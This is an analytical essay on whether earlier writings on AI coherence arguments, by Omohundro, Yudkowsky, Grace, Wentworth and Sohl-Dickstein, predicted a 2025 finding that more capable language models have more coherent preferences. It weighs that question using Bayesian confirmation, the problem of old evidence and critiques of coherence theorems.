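Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, have a formula for how much a result should change someone's mind. If H is a theory and E is a result, then

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The last fraction gives the odds on the theory before the result, and the left-hand side gives the odds after it. The remaining fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false.

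Suppose someone who had never heard of general relativity would have considered any gap in Mercury's orbit between 0 and 100 arcseconds equally likely. A gap between 40 and 50 would then have a one in ten chance. If general relativity makes a gap in that range practically certain, the likelihood ratio is 10, and odds of 1 to 20 on the theory become 1 to 2.

Nothing in the formula refers to dates. The probability of Mercury's motion given Einstein's equations would be the same if he had published them in 1850. John Maynard Keynes drew the conclusion that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". A hypothesis that somebody proposes in advance usually has other reasons behind it, he argued, and those reasons make it more credible than a hypothesis with nothing going for it except its fit to the data. For the coherence thesis, the other reasons would be arguments like the money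 pump. (People in AI safety had a version of this dispute in 2021, over whether utility theory needs advance predictions.)

Clark Glymour noticed in 1980 that the formula seems to discount even good evidence if it was already known. By 1915 everyone was certain of Mercury's motion, so its probability was 1 whether or not general relativity is true. That makes both halves of the likelihood ratio 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the most celebrated piece of evidence for general relativity would not support it. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*. Colin Howson's remedy was to use the probabilities that a person would have assigned without knowing the result. In a later article, Howson still held that the problem has a straightforward Bayesian solution, and Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, attributes the problem to an elementary error by Glymour.

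Howson's remedy works in principle but is hard to apply. To judge the 2025 trend, we have to estimate how likely it looked in January 2025, even though we have already seen the plots. Events tend to look more foreseeable after they happen, but this doesn't affect what people wrote down beforehand.

### What a date is evidence of

The formula also applies to a theory that someone has adjusted to fit the data. For example, a theory might have a parameter with ten equally plausible values, each implying a different result. Choosing the value that matches the data makes the theory imply the observed result with certainty, but the theory with that value was only a tenth as probable as the theory as a whole. If the ten results were also equally likely on every other view, the gain and the loss cancel exactly, and the theory is as credible as it was before anyone saw the data.

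It can be hard to tell whether a real theory can be adjusted to fit the data and whether someone has done so, so the date of a prediction is useful evidence. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagines two people with the same theory of 100 coin tosses. One watched the first 99 tosses, recites them, and adds that the last will be heads. The other wrote down all 100 in advance and has been right 99 times. Almost anyone would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so she must have some method that works.

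Marc Lange changes the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Anyone can see that pattern and continue it, so it hardly matters whether someone wrote the sequence down before or after seeing the tosses. An advance forecast is worth more when the evidence could have been fitted together in many ways.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the difference to noise in data. A curve with enough bends will pass through every point on a graph, errors included, and then predict the next point badly. They imagine Annie Accommodator, who has all the data before she proposes her theory, and Penny Predictor, who has only part of it and correctly predicts the rest. Annie may have fitted her curve to errors anywhere in the data, whereas Penny can't have fitted hers to errors in data she didn't have. But anyone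 who can examine both theories can check for overfitting directly, for instance by taking the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. Once both theories have been scored this way, it no longer matters which one was fitted to all the data and which one predicted some of it.

The coherence thesis is stated in prose essays about AI risk, so nobody can count its adjustable parameters. Its defenders can shift the meaning of "coherent", "capable" or "in the limit" without noticing. To judge whether the thesis predicted a result or was fitted to it afterward, we therefore have to rely mostly on the history of what was claimed and when.

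One drawback of publishing a forecast in advance is that whoever collects the data knows what result is expected. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that explanations fitted afterward have an advantage here, because researchers are less likely to have manipulated their data to suit a theory that didn't exist yet. For example, the astronomers who measured Mercury's orbit couldn't have been trying to support Einstein's theory, which came later. Mazeika and colleagues set out to test for expected utility, so they knew the theory before they collected their data. That doesn't suggest dishonesty, but it is a reason to examine the choices they made in the study.

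### What is it worth to get the direction right?

The coherence thesis implies at most that coherence goes up. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, explains why getting only the direction right is weak evidence for a theory. Meehl, a psychologist, was analyzing data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors with his colleague David Lykken. Of all the possible pairs of 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, 91% had a statistically significant relationship. In data about people, nearly everything is related to nearly everything else, at least slightly. A psychologist who predicts that one group will score higher than another is therefore almost sure to find a difference in a large enough study, and it will go the predicted way about half the time even if the theory is worthless. Meehl compares this to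 a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on April 17 in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

Correctly predicting only the direction of a difference has a likelihood ratio of at most 2 (1 divided by ½). Better measurement doesn't raise that limit, because it only makes the researcher more likely to detect whatever difference there is. Better measurement helps a great deal in physics, where theories yield numbers. If astronomers had narrowed Mercury's gap to between 42 and 44 arcseconds, the chance of a prediction landing in that range by luck would have fallen from one in ten to one in fifty, and the likelihood ratio would have risen from 10 to 50. A theory that predicted only that Mercury's perihelion moves faster than Newton's physics implies would still have had a ratio of 2.

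The probability of one half is correct only if a rise and a fall are equally likely without the theory. If there were other reasons to expect a rise, the ratio is closer to 1.

Deborah Mayo's *severe test* applies to both the theory and the analysis. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A hypothesis built from the data can still pass. If a teacher averages a class's SAT scores and reports an average of 1,100, the claim comes entirely from the scores, but it is about as well supported as a claim can be, because the same arithmetic would have given a different number if the average were not 1,100.

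Mayo contrasts this with a study that looked for correlations between many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, and many later traits, such as nail biting and adjustment to school. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. A researcher who picks those out and then declares a link has used a procedure that would have produced a finding even if no link existed.

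Some adjustments to an analysis are legitimate. When astronomers tested Einstein's prediction of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919, one of three sets of results appeared to refute him. They threw it out because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they were right to do so because they had good evidence of the damage. Another philosopher, Robert Hudson, thinks their grounds for discarding the results were more doubtful.

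### Five tests

These disputes raise five questions. A result can support a theory even if the answer to some of them is no, as Mercury's orbit did for general relativity. The fourth matters most, because if every other view also led people to expect the result, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however early the prediction was made.

1. Was the forecast dated before the result? For Mercury the answer is no, and it matters little, because anyone can check that Einstein's equations contain nothing to adjust. It matters more for a thesis in ordinary language. The cutoff for the 2025 trend is February 12, 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues released their first version.

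2. Does the forecast follow from the theory? Einstein got from his equations to 43 arcseconds by calculation. The coherence thesis needs a chain of reasoning that leads from agents who lose money through their inconsistent choices to chat models that answer "A" or "B", and every extra assumption in the chain needs some support of its own.

3. Was the forecast specific about the measure, the systems and the size of the effect? "Advanced AI will be coherent" is compatible with a great many plots. A forecast that preference cycles would become ten times rarer between the weakest and strongest chat models of 2024 would have been compatible with few.

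4. Would rival views have led people to expect something else? Newton's theory left Mercury's 43 arcseconds unexplained, and so did a competing theory of gravity by Gunnar Nordström, which Besso checked in 1914. The rivals of the coherence thesis include the view that language models have no stable preferences, and also the much duller view that better models are better at most things.

5. Did people leave the theory and the analysis unadjusted? This covers defenders who reinterpret the thesis after seeing the result, and researchers who choose their measures, models or exclusions with the thesis in mind. An adjustment isn't damning if there was a good reason for it that had nothing to do with how the result came out.

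## What had been forecast before February 2025?

Writers on AI risk had predicted coherent machines many times before February 12, 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues released their results. Most of these predictions concern machines much more capable than the ones in the study, and they allow exceptions so broad that a flat trend wouldn't have refuted them. Eliezer Yudkowsky came closest in 2021, with a one-sentence forecast about neural networks that resembles the study's lottery measure. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google, made the most explicit forecast about how coherence changes with intelligence, predicting that more intelligent systems would be less coherent.

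### Machines that repair themselves

Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* on his website on November 30, 2007, and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He counted the push toward rational economic behavior as one of these drives.

Omohundro's claim covers language models only because it is so general. In his 2008 talk, he applied the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all the ones that other speakers at the conference had described. He also had in mind all of expected utility theory, which requires more than preferences without cycles. His rational agent has a utility function and a set of subjective probabilities, which it updates as evidence comes in. A test with lotteries therefore fairly tests his prediction,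 provided that the systems are powerful enough.

Omohundro expected systems to become rational by inspecting and rewriting themselves. GPT-4o did not find and fix cycles in its own preferences; whatever coherence it has came from OpenAI's training. A machine that could rewrite itself but left a wasteful and easily fixed irrationality in place would be evidence against Omohundro's forecast, although he allowed that some repairs would take more resources than they were worth. No chat model of 2024 could rewrite itself, so none could have provided that evidence. Since a flat trend in coherence across those models would not have counted against his forecast, a rising trend is at most weak evidence for it.

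Yudkowsky has admitted to a related mistake. In a written debate published in November 2021, he and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed how the success of deep learning had affected older arguments about self-improving AI, which Yudkowsky had been making since about 2008. Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen that developers would get so far by "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (TPUs are Google's AI chips). He maintained that his arguments weren't wrong about self-improvement, and that something else had simply happened first. Ngo replied that anyone who relied on those arguments had also assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make them less relevant, and that the arguments were wrong once that assumption was included. Crediting Omohundro with the 2025 trend would have the same problem, because his reasons concern machines that repair themselves, whereas people trained the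 models that showed the trend.

### Yudkowsky's exceptions

Yudkowsky's argument in the Arbital entry on optimized agents doesn't depend on the machine rewriting itself. The entry is undated, but he wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* for the same website in 2017. He comes close to describing a trend when he writes that his argument implies "a path from incoherent non-advanced agents to coherent advanced agents" as they undergo more optimization. One kind of optimization he mentions is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Developers now use it to turn text predictors into chat models.

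Yudkowsky describes only the start and end points, so almost any pattern of change between them would fit his description. For example, coherence might rise steadily with capability, or stay low until systems were far beyond GPT-4o.

He also lists ways the argument could fail. One is a training process strong enough to produce a very capable agent but sure to overlook some particular incoherence. Another is an incoherence that does the agent no damage, so that removing it isn't worth even a little computing power. Either exception could apply to a chat model's "A" and "B" answers. A cycle among hypothetical outcomes does the model no harm, and developers training a model to write code have little reason to check whether it ranks kayaks consistently. If cycles had been as common in GPT-4o as in the smallest models, a defender of the thesis could have pointed to these exceptions in good faith,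 because Yudkowsky had published them years earlier.

To refute the main claim in the entry, somebody would have to name a large, damaging inconsistency in advance and then find it in a highly optimized agent. People can already do something like this with weak chat models, some of which will predictably favor the answer "A" whichever outcome they see first. Whether that counts depends on whether such models are "highly optimized", and Yudkowsky could reasonably deny it. (In a companion entry he put the probability at 75% that any AI powerful enough to matter for human survival will have been under strong, general optimization pressure. It is one of the few numbers in this literature, and it isn't about coherence.)

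In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky is more cautious. He asks what properties a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence might appear to have, "by default and barring special cases", if we couldn't see it running in circles. His "interim answer" is probabilities, utility functions and expected utility. He assumes the absence of visible circles rather than predicting it, so the fall in preference cycles in 2025 doesn't confirm his forecast. The lottery result is relevant, because the best models rarely go in circles and so, by his forecast, should value gambles approximately as expected utility requires. An advanced system that avoided visible waste but valued gambles by some other rule would count against the forecast.

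### A force of unknown strength

Grace's essay, published on March 25, 2021, includes the example of a fictional Assistant-Bot, which is more like a modern chatbot than Omohundro's chess robot. The bot agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week for an upgrade it can't use. These choices could make sense if the bot enjoys talking to the gym's sales bot. But if it only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, then the bot, its makers and its users all have a reason to change how it decides.

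She also guesses that an agent that becomes more coherent will probably resemble its old self with fewer conflicts. For instance, if it is indifferent about trading any number from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. This idea is testable, but only by following one model through its training, and the 2025 study compares separate finished models.

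Grace does not conclude from these arguments that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She writes that an incentive for something doesn't mean it will happen. She also isn't sure that the arguments apply to a system with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, which is roughly how skeptics describe language models. The strength of the incentive is unknown and nobody has measured the pressures against it, so her view is compatible with coherence that rises, stays flat or falls. She is the most careful of the early writers, and the 2025 result could do the least to prove her right or wrong.

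In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales traces the argument from Omohundro through Yudkowsky to Grace and others, and restates it as a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems roughly comparable to humans at creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks. He argues that the standard argument for the prediction fails, because nobody has shown that violating one of the axioms behind expected utility exposes an agent to a sure loss, and then looks for more plausible versions. He also cites two surveys in which the estimated chance of human-level AI by about 2060 is 50%. Bales doesn't rely heavily on those dates, but he was writing in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, and he did not take the prediction to be about chatbots.

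### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

Ngo began this part of his debate with Yudkowsky by asking whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo program was much deeper evidence. He said that evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and that they had also gone to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for successful predictions somebody had made using the theory, not for evidence in general.

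Yudkowsky answered that there aren't many, because people have usually already made the theory's deep predictions on shallower grounds. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imaginary skeptic called Simplicio objects that he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates. When the psychologist explains that the prediction is about orgasms, Simplicio says everybody already knew that. Yudkowsky argued that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it, and that without evolution, organisms could just as easily have wanted things associated with rolling down hills.

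Yudkowsky is right that familiar facts can be strong evidence. If evolution makes it nearly certain that animals enjoy sex, and otherwise any of a hundred activities would have been equally likely, the likelihood ratio favors evolution by about 100 to 1, however long people have known the fact. The 2025 trend has stronger rival explanations, including the shallow expectation that better models do better on most tests. If that expectation already predicts the trend, the trend adds little support for the deeper theory. His explanation for the lack of novel predictions is therefore also a reason not to give this one too much weight.

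Ngo agreed that most of a theory's predictions won't be new. But he said people had used the theory of evolution to make some novel predictions, and expected utility theory should have produced some too if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed. In response, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI that is otherwise "a large blob of layers", once trained until it starts solving lots of novel problems, will tend to put weights on aspects of outcomes and on the different ways the future could go. He said it will usually, roughly, multiply those weights when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans.

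Ngo repeated that he was asking for successful predictions, and nobody in 2021 could tell whether this one would succeed. Yudkowsky responded by predicting that people will want some things more than others, consider some possibilities more likely than others, and prefer actions that lead to what they want through possibilities they consider likely. He said his fears about AI didn't depend on anything more exotic.

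Ngo objected that any theory could make claims of that kind. He argued that people who find a theory that elegantly matches the data they already have tend to overestimate how much the data support it, and that falsifiable predictions are about the only reliable protection against this. He was surprised that Yudkowsky seemed unconcerned about the lack of them. Yudkowsky answered that we have only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, so we can either reason carefully about those or rely on theories we haven't admitted to having. Ngo thought the shortage of examples made it worse that the theory had made no successful predictions about the two we do have.

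They also disagreed about what sort of theory it is. Yudkowsky compared it to addition and probability, and asked what novel prediction had ever come from the notion of probability. Ngo answered with most applications of the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by that standard he could claim credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as those for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought such credit would be too easy to claim and invalid, but Ngo considered these examples better than nothing.

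Yudkowsky never claimed the theory had the record Ngo wanted. He described its claims about people as "not advance predictions, but predictions nonetheless", and said if this were thermodynamics he would announce the answer and end the debate. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has a guess about which way is north and shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map. The moderator, Nate Soares, said they seemed to be going in a circle, and they moved on to how governments would react to AI.

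### Yudkowsky's forecast and the lottery measure

Three years later, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. That also involves multiplying weights, so the test may bear on whether Yudkowsky's forecast came true, but his wording only partly matches what they tested.

"A large blob of layers" describes a language model well. Referring to neural networks took little foresight by 2021, but it is more specific than referring to "AI systems of any design".

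Yudkowsky's forecast applies to an AI trained "to the point where it starts solving lots of novel problems", but he doesn't say where that threshold lies. If every model of 2024 fell short of it, the forecast doesn't apply to any of them. If GPT-4o was past it and Qwen2.5 0.5B wasn't, the forecast covers only GPT-4o, and the smaller model could multiply just as well without contradicting it. Either way, the forecast doesn't include a gradual rise. The study's capability scale is also a poor match for this threshold, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge.

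Next, the AI will "value aspects of outcomes with weights". An aspect might be the amount of money or suffering in an outcome. Someone who knew the weights could calculate the value of an outcome the model had never seen. The lottery measure assigns a single utility to each whole outcome, such as $100 or $0, and doesn't break it down into aspects.

It will also "weight possible paths through time". In the explicit lotteries, the prompt supplies the weights, such as "50%", so the model doesn't have to estimate how the world will unfold. The implicit lotteries come closer to testing this, because the model has to estimate how likely a particular Democrat is to win the presidency, but they show a weaker correlation with MMLU.

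The best match is the multiplication, which Yudkowsky expected "by default, usually, roughly". The lottery error measures how far a model is from multiplying correctly, but Yudkowsky didn't say how large an error would still count as "roughly". A supporter could say that the lowest errors in the study, about 0.3, fit the forecast, and it is hard to name an error that would have forced the supporter to concede that it had failed.

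Finally, Yudkowsky's forecast was that the AI will multiply in order to "allocate limited resources between mutually conflicting plans". The lottery measure doesn't test this, because the models have no budget or plans and get nothing for their answers. It records what a model says it prefers, while Yudkowsky was forecasting what an AI does. A closer test would give an agent a fixed amount of money or computing time to divide among competing projects, and check whether it divides it according to how valuable and how likely each project's success is.

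Yudkowsky said more than three years in advance that capable neural networks would combine values and probabilities in roughly the way expected utility requires. He deserves some credit, because the better models of 2024 do this to some extent when answering hypothetical questions. If the best models had ignored probabilities entirely, his forecast would have looked worse, although he could still have said that they weren't solving enough novel problems. He deserves little credit for the trend, which he didn't mention.

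### What a bacterium shouldn't do

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Ngo's request was easier to satisfy. In the discussion after the debate, he offered a prediction about bacteria and said he hadn't seen any data on whether it was true.

A bacterium can often turn chemical A into chemical B and B back into A, because some environments have plenty of A and others have plenty of B. Suppose making B from A uses a molecule of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. A cell that ran both reactions at once would use up ATP and end up with the chemicals it started with. Wentworth predicted that the cell would suppress one of the reactions, depending on which chemical is more abundant.

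He then extended this to whole networks of reactions. At any given time, it should be possible to assign a value to every chemical in the cell's metabolism such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable ingredients into less valuable products. If v stands for value, the cell should allow the two reactions only if

A + ATP → B: v(B) ≥ v(A) + v(ATP)

B → A: v(A) ≥ v(B)

Both can hold only if v(ATP) is zero or less, so a cell for which energy is valuable shouldn't run both. This has the same structure as Gustafsson's money pump, with ATP in place of the dean's $20 fees. Wentworth also sketched a version with uncertainty, in which the value of stored fat should be a weighted average of its value in each environment the organism might face next, with consistent weights.

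Wentworth allowed for exceptions. Cells can't easily stop reactions that happen spontaneously, and their signaling networks sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. One commenter worried that the prediction couldn't be refuted, because Wentworth had said that a violation would probably reveal a useful function that biologists hadn't yet understood. Wentworth replied that this was also a prediction. If biologists investigated an apparent waste of energy and found no hidden function, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

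Wentworth's forecast specifies a kind of system, something to measure, and a result that would count against utility theory. It can be tested without deciding whether a bacterium is "sufficiently advanced". The forecast does not apply to language models, but it shows that in 2021 someone could draw a specific prediction from utility theory in a few paragraphs.

### A forecast in the opposite direction

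On March 9, 2023, Sohl-Dickstein published an essay on what he called the hot mess theory, which holds that agents generally behave less coherently as they get smarter. He based this partly on personal observation. He wrote that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. In his experience, when language models did something unexpected, their behavior was poorly conceived and changed with small details of the prompt or the random seed, and they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. He also argued that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, so making a system maximize a single utility function should become harder as it becomes more intelligent.

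To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew. All had a PhD or were working toward one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and sorted.) The six sorting by coherence were asked, in one of several phrasings, how well each entity's behavior "can be explained as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function". Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell any of the participants his hypothesis.

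Among living creatures, among organizations and among machine-learning models, the entities that ranked higher in intelligence ranked lower in coherence. The machine-learning models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The evidence is thin, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged this by calling the survey a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed wildly about coherence, so they may have been judging different things. People may also fail to recognize the goals of more intelligent creatures. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub found the survey neat and the arguments reasonable, but thought they were too weak to support the conclusions, and preferred to ask how much influence a system has on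 its environment.

The survey is more useful as a record of opinion. To judge how surprising the 2025 trend was, we need to know what people expected before they saw it, and a small group of well-informed researchers had written down their impressions two years earlier. They saw the smarter machine-learning models as less coherent, so anyone extrapolating from that would have expected the 2025 plots to show the opposite trend. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* similarly said that strong coherence seemed unlikely to emerge from deep learning.

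Sohl-Dickstein also proposed better measurements for machine-learning models. He suggested measuring intelligence by the number of parameters or the computing power used in training, and coherence by how much a model's performance changes with small changes to the task or the random seed. The 2025 study's average confidence is roughly similar to this coherence measure, since it is high when a model gives the same answer across repeated samples and in both orders of the options. Average confidence rises with MMLU scores, so the result on the measure closest to his proposal went against his expectation. However, choosing consistently between a kayak and a horse is very different from carrying out a task consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes how he and his colleagues returned to the question with measurements of newer models.

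He wrote that he would change his mind if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, which might happen if sufficiently intelligent systems examined their own behavior and made themselves more coherent. In that case, he wrote, we should worry about the scarier kind of misalignment, in which an AI single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal. None of the thesis's defenders had described so plainly the trend that Mazeika and colleagues later reported, but he described it as a warning sign and didn't expect to see it.

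### Models, measure and slope

A forecast that fully anticipated the 2025 result would have been specifically about language models, included a way to measure the coherence of their preferences, and predicted that this coherence would rise with capability. The table compares the forecasts on these points.

| Date | Forecast | Systems | Measure | Change with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Omohundro | Sufficiently advanced AI of any design | None | Approaches rationality through self-improvement |
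| Undated | Arbital | Highly optimized agents | Whether people can name a large incoherence in advance | From incoherent to coherent, at no stated rate |
| 2017 | *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* | Sufficiently advanced machine intelligence | None | None given |
| March 2021 | Grace | Agents with something like preferences | None | A push upward of unknown strength |
| November 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky | Large neural networks that solve many novel problems | How they divide limited resources, with no numbers | None given, only a threshold |
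| November 2021 | Wentworth | Bacteria | Which reactions the cell suppresses | Not applicable |
| March 2023 | Sohl-Dickstein | Machine-learning models, animals, people and institutions | Expert rankings, with robustness proposed for later tests | Down |

None of these is a forecast that larger language models would be more coherent by a specified measure. A supporter of the thesis could have made one by writing "larger language models will have fewer preference cycles." OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020, and anyone with access could have asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes.

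Mazeika and colleagues don't mention such a forecast in their review of earlier work. They write that researchers have "long speculated" that complex AIs might form goals and values their developers didn't program, and they cite earlier writing by Dan Hendrycks, one of the study's authors, as an example. This speculation is broader than the claim that larger models have more coherent preferences. The paper also cites experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models chose rationally in small tasks, such as dividing up a budget, and describes the results as hints of deeper consistency. Those results would have made a forecast easier by 2024, and less impressive. Someone may still find a more exact forecast on a forecasting platform or in the team's earlier papers. If it predates February 12, 2025, it would be stronger evidence than any of the essays in the table.

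## Do the coherence arguments imply that larger language models will be more coherent?

Nobody seems to have published the forecast, but the trend could still count in favor of the coherence arguments if it followed from them, as the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit follows from Einstein's equations. However, deriving more consistent "A" or "B" answers in larger chat models from the money-pump argument requires at least four more premises about what training does to language models, and most of them are doubtful for the models of 2023 and 2024.

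### Four extra premises

The argument starts from the claim that an agent who departs from expected utility risks a sure loss. A defender of the coherence thesis could continue like this:

1. Losses of this kind occur during training and lower the model's score.
2. Training gets rid of the losses by making the model's preferences more coherent, and does so more thoroughly in more capable models.
3. The coherence extends to what a model says about outcomes that had nothing to do with its training, such as whether it would rather receive a kayak or a horse.
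4. All this has already happened to a visible degree in the chat models of 2023 and 2024.

Someone could accept the thesis and reject any of these. Suppose a believer gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true. All four then hold with a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If one of them fails, coherence might still rise with scale for some unrelated reason, and suppose that has an even chance. The probability of a rise if the thesis is true is then

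0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62

Without the thesis, the probability of a rise is 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 1.24. The ratio would have been 2 if the thesis had made the rise certain. The 70% is made up, but any chain of uncertain premises weakens the evidence in this way.

### Is there a theorem?

The starting claim also has problems. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* opens with the usual version, that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility must be following a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that no theorem establishes claims like this.

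The best-known candidate is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which shows that preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions, namely completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that someone who prefers X to Y still prefers X after mixing each with the same chance of Z. Continuity requires that if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. The theorem does not concern losses or dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

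That leaves money pumps, which are arguments with debatable assumptions, not theorems. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so Thornley concentrates on completeness.

In Thornley's example, a woman can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't help her decide, although she would rather have the egg with the dollar than without it. Suppose she has the egg and the dollar, and a trader offers her the album for both. She might accept. If he then offers her the egg alone for the album, she might accept that too, and she would have given away a dollar for nothing.

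But she can avoid the second trade by adopting a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album. The rule doesn't make her act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the rule protects her from every money pump for completeness, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee both the trades and her own later choices. She can therefore avoid exploitation without being an expected-utility maximizer.

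She would do badly in the 2025 study if she answered at random whenever she had no preference. She would always choose the egg with the dollar over the egg alone, and would split her answers evenly when comparing either one with the album. A quarter of the time, she would choose the egg alone over the album, the album over the egg with the dollar, and the egg with the dollar over the egg alone, which is a cycle. Making all three choices at random would produce cycles just as often. Her choices also wouldn't fit a Thurstonian model, because the even splits require all three options to have the same average utility, while her consistent preference for the extra dollar requires the egg with the dollar to have a higher average utility than the egg alone.

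Training could remove every opportunity to exploit a model and still leave it looking incoherent by the study's measures. To avoid exploitation, such a model would need some way to remember what it had turned down. It lacks this when researchers ask each question separately, but it isn't trading anything then, so it can't be exploited.

Shah accepts that the complete class theorem applies only to agents with complete and transitive preferences, but thinks leaving out that condition does little harm. Thornley thinks it does a lot of harm, because completeness and transitivity are much of what the coherence arguments are supposed to establish. Thornley's argument is stronger for the 2025 trend, because the study uses confidence to test for completeness and cycles to test for transitivity, and a theorem that assumes these properties can't be used to predict them. Wentworth has argued separately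 that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, while Sami Petersen has argued that they needn't.

Some of Thornley's critics use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any theorem that bears on whether agents are coherent. Thornley doesn't mind the usage but points out that such theorems can't establish what the argument needs. He also allows that ordinary training may produce expected-utility maximizers for other reasons. If it does, the prediction of the trend should be credited to those reasons.

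### How coherent is fairly coherent?

Wentworth also conceded that he knew of no theorem about *approximate* coherence, although he thought this was because nobody had done the work yet. This matters even more for a trend, because the classic theorems separate agents that meet the conditions exactly from agents that don't. Both Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-4o are in the second group, and the 2025 study is entirely about differences within that group.

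Another participant in the same discussion described an agent that cares partly about expected utility and partly about keeping its actions random. The commenter thought this resembled a chat model, which training pushes toward highly rated answers but also holds close to the original text predictor. In a simple version, the probability that the agent chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(x) − u(y)]))

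Here u is utility, and β is how strongly utility, rather than randomness, determines the agent's choices. If the kayak's utility is 0.2 higher than the horse's, the agent picks the kayak 55% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 10. Its utilities are the same in both cases, but it would look far more coherent in the second. Predicting the trend requires a reason to think that larger models have a higher β, and no coherence theorem provides one.

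### A model that wants to answer "A"

Shah's main objection, which would apply even if the theorems had no flaws, is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Grace gives the example of a creature that lies on the ground twitching. It perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. An agent can therefore be coherent without being goal-directed, and calling it an expected-utility maximizer doesn't rule out anything it might do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point, since an agent could always have a utility function that ranks its actual history above all others. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, also considers the argument sound, but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence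 and goal-directed behavior.

Some weak language models come close to being a real example, because they tend to answer "A" whatever the options are. A model that always did so would have perfectly coherent preferences about letters. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so they would count it as indifferent between the outcomes. This is a sensible way to test whether a model ranks outcomes, but expected utility theory gives no reason to look for preferences about kayaks rather than letters. The researchers chose to look at outcomes, and anyone who predicts that models will become coherent about outcomes needs a reason beyond the theory.

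Shah later agreed that expected utility theory rules out some behavior if we know what a system would do in situations that never arise, which we can often find out for software. The study partly does this by asking each model thousands of separate questions. Shah still held that the coherence arguments don't imply that AI is dangerous unless we add assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

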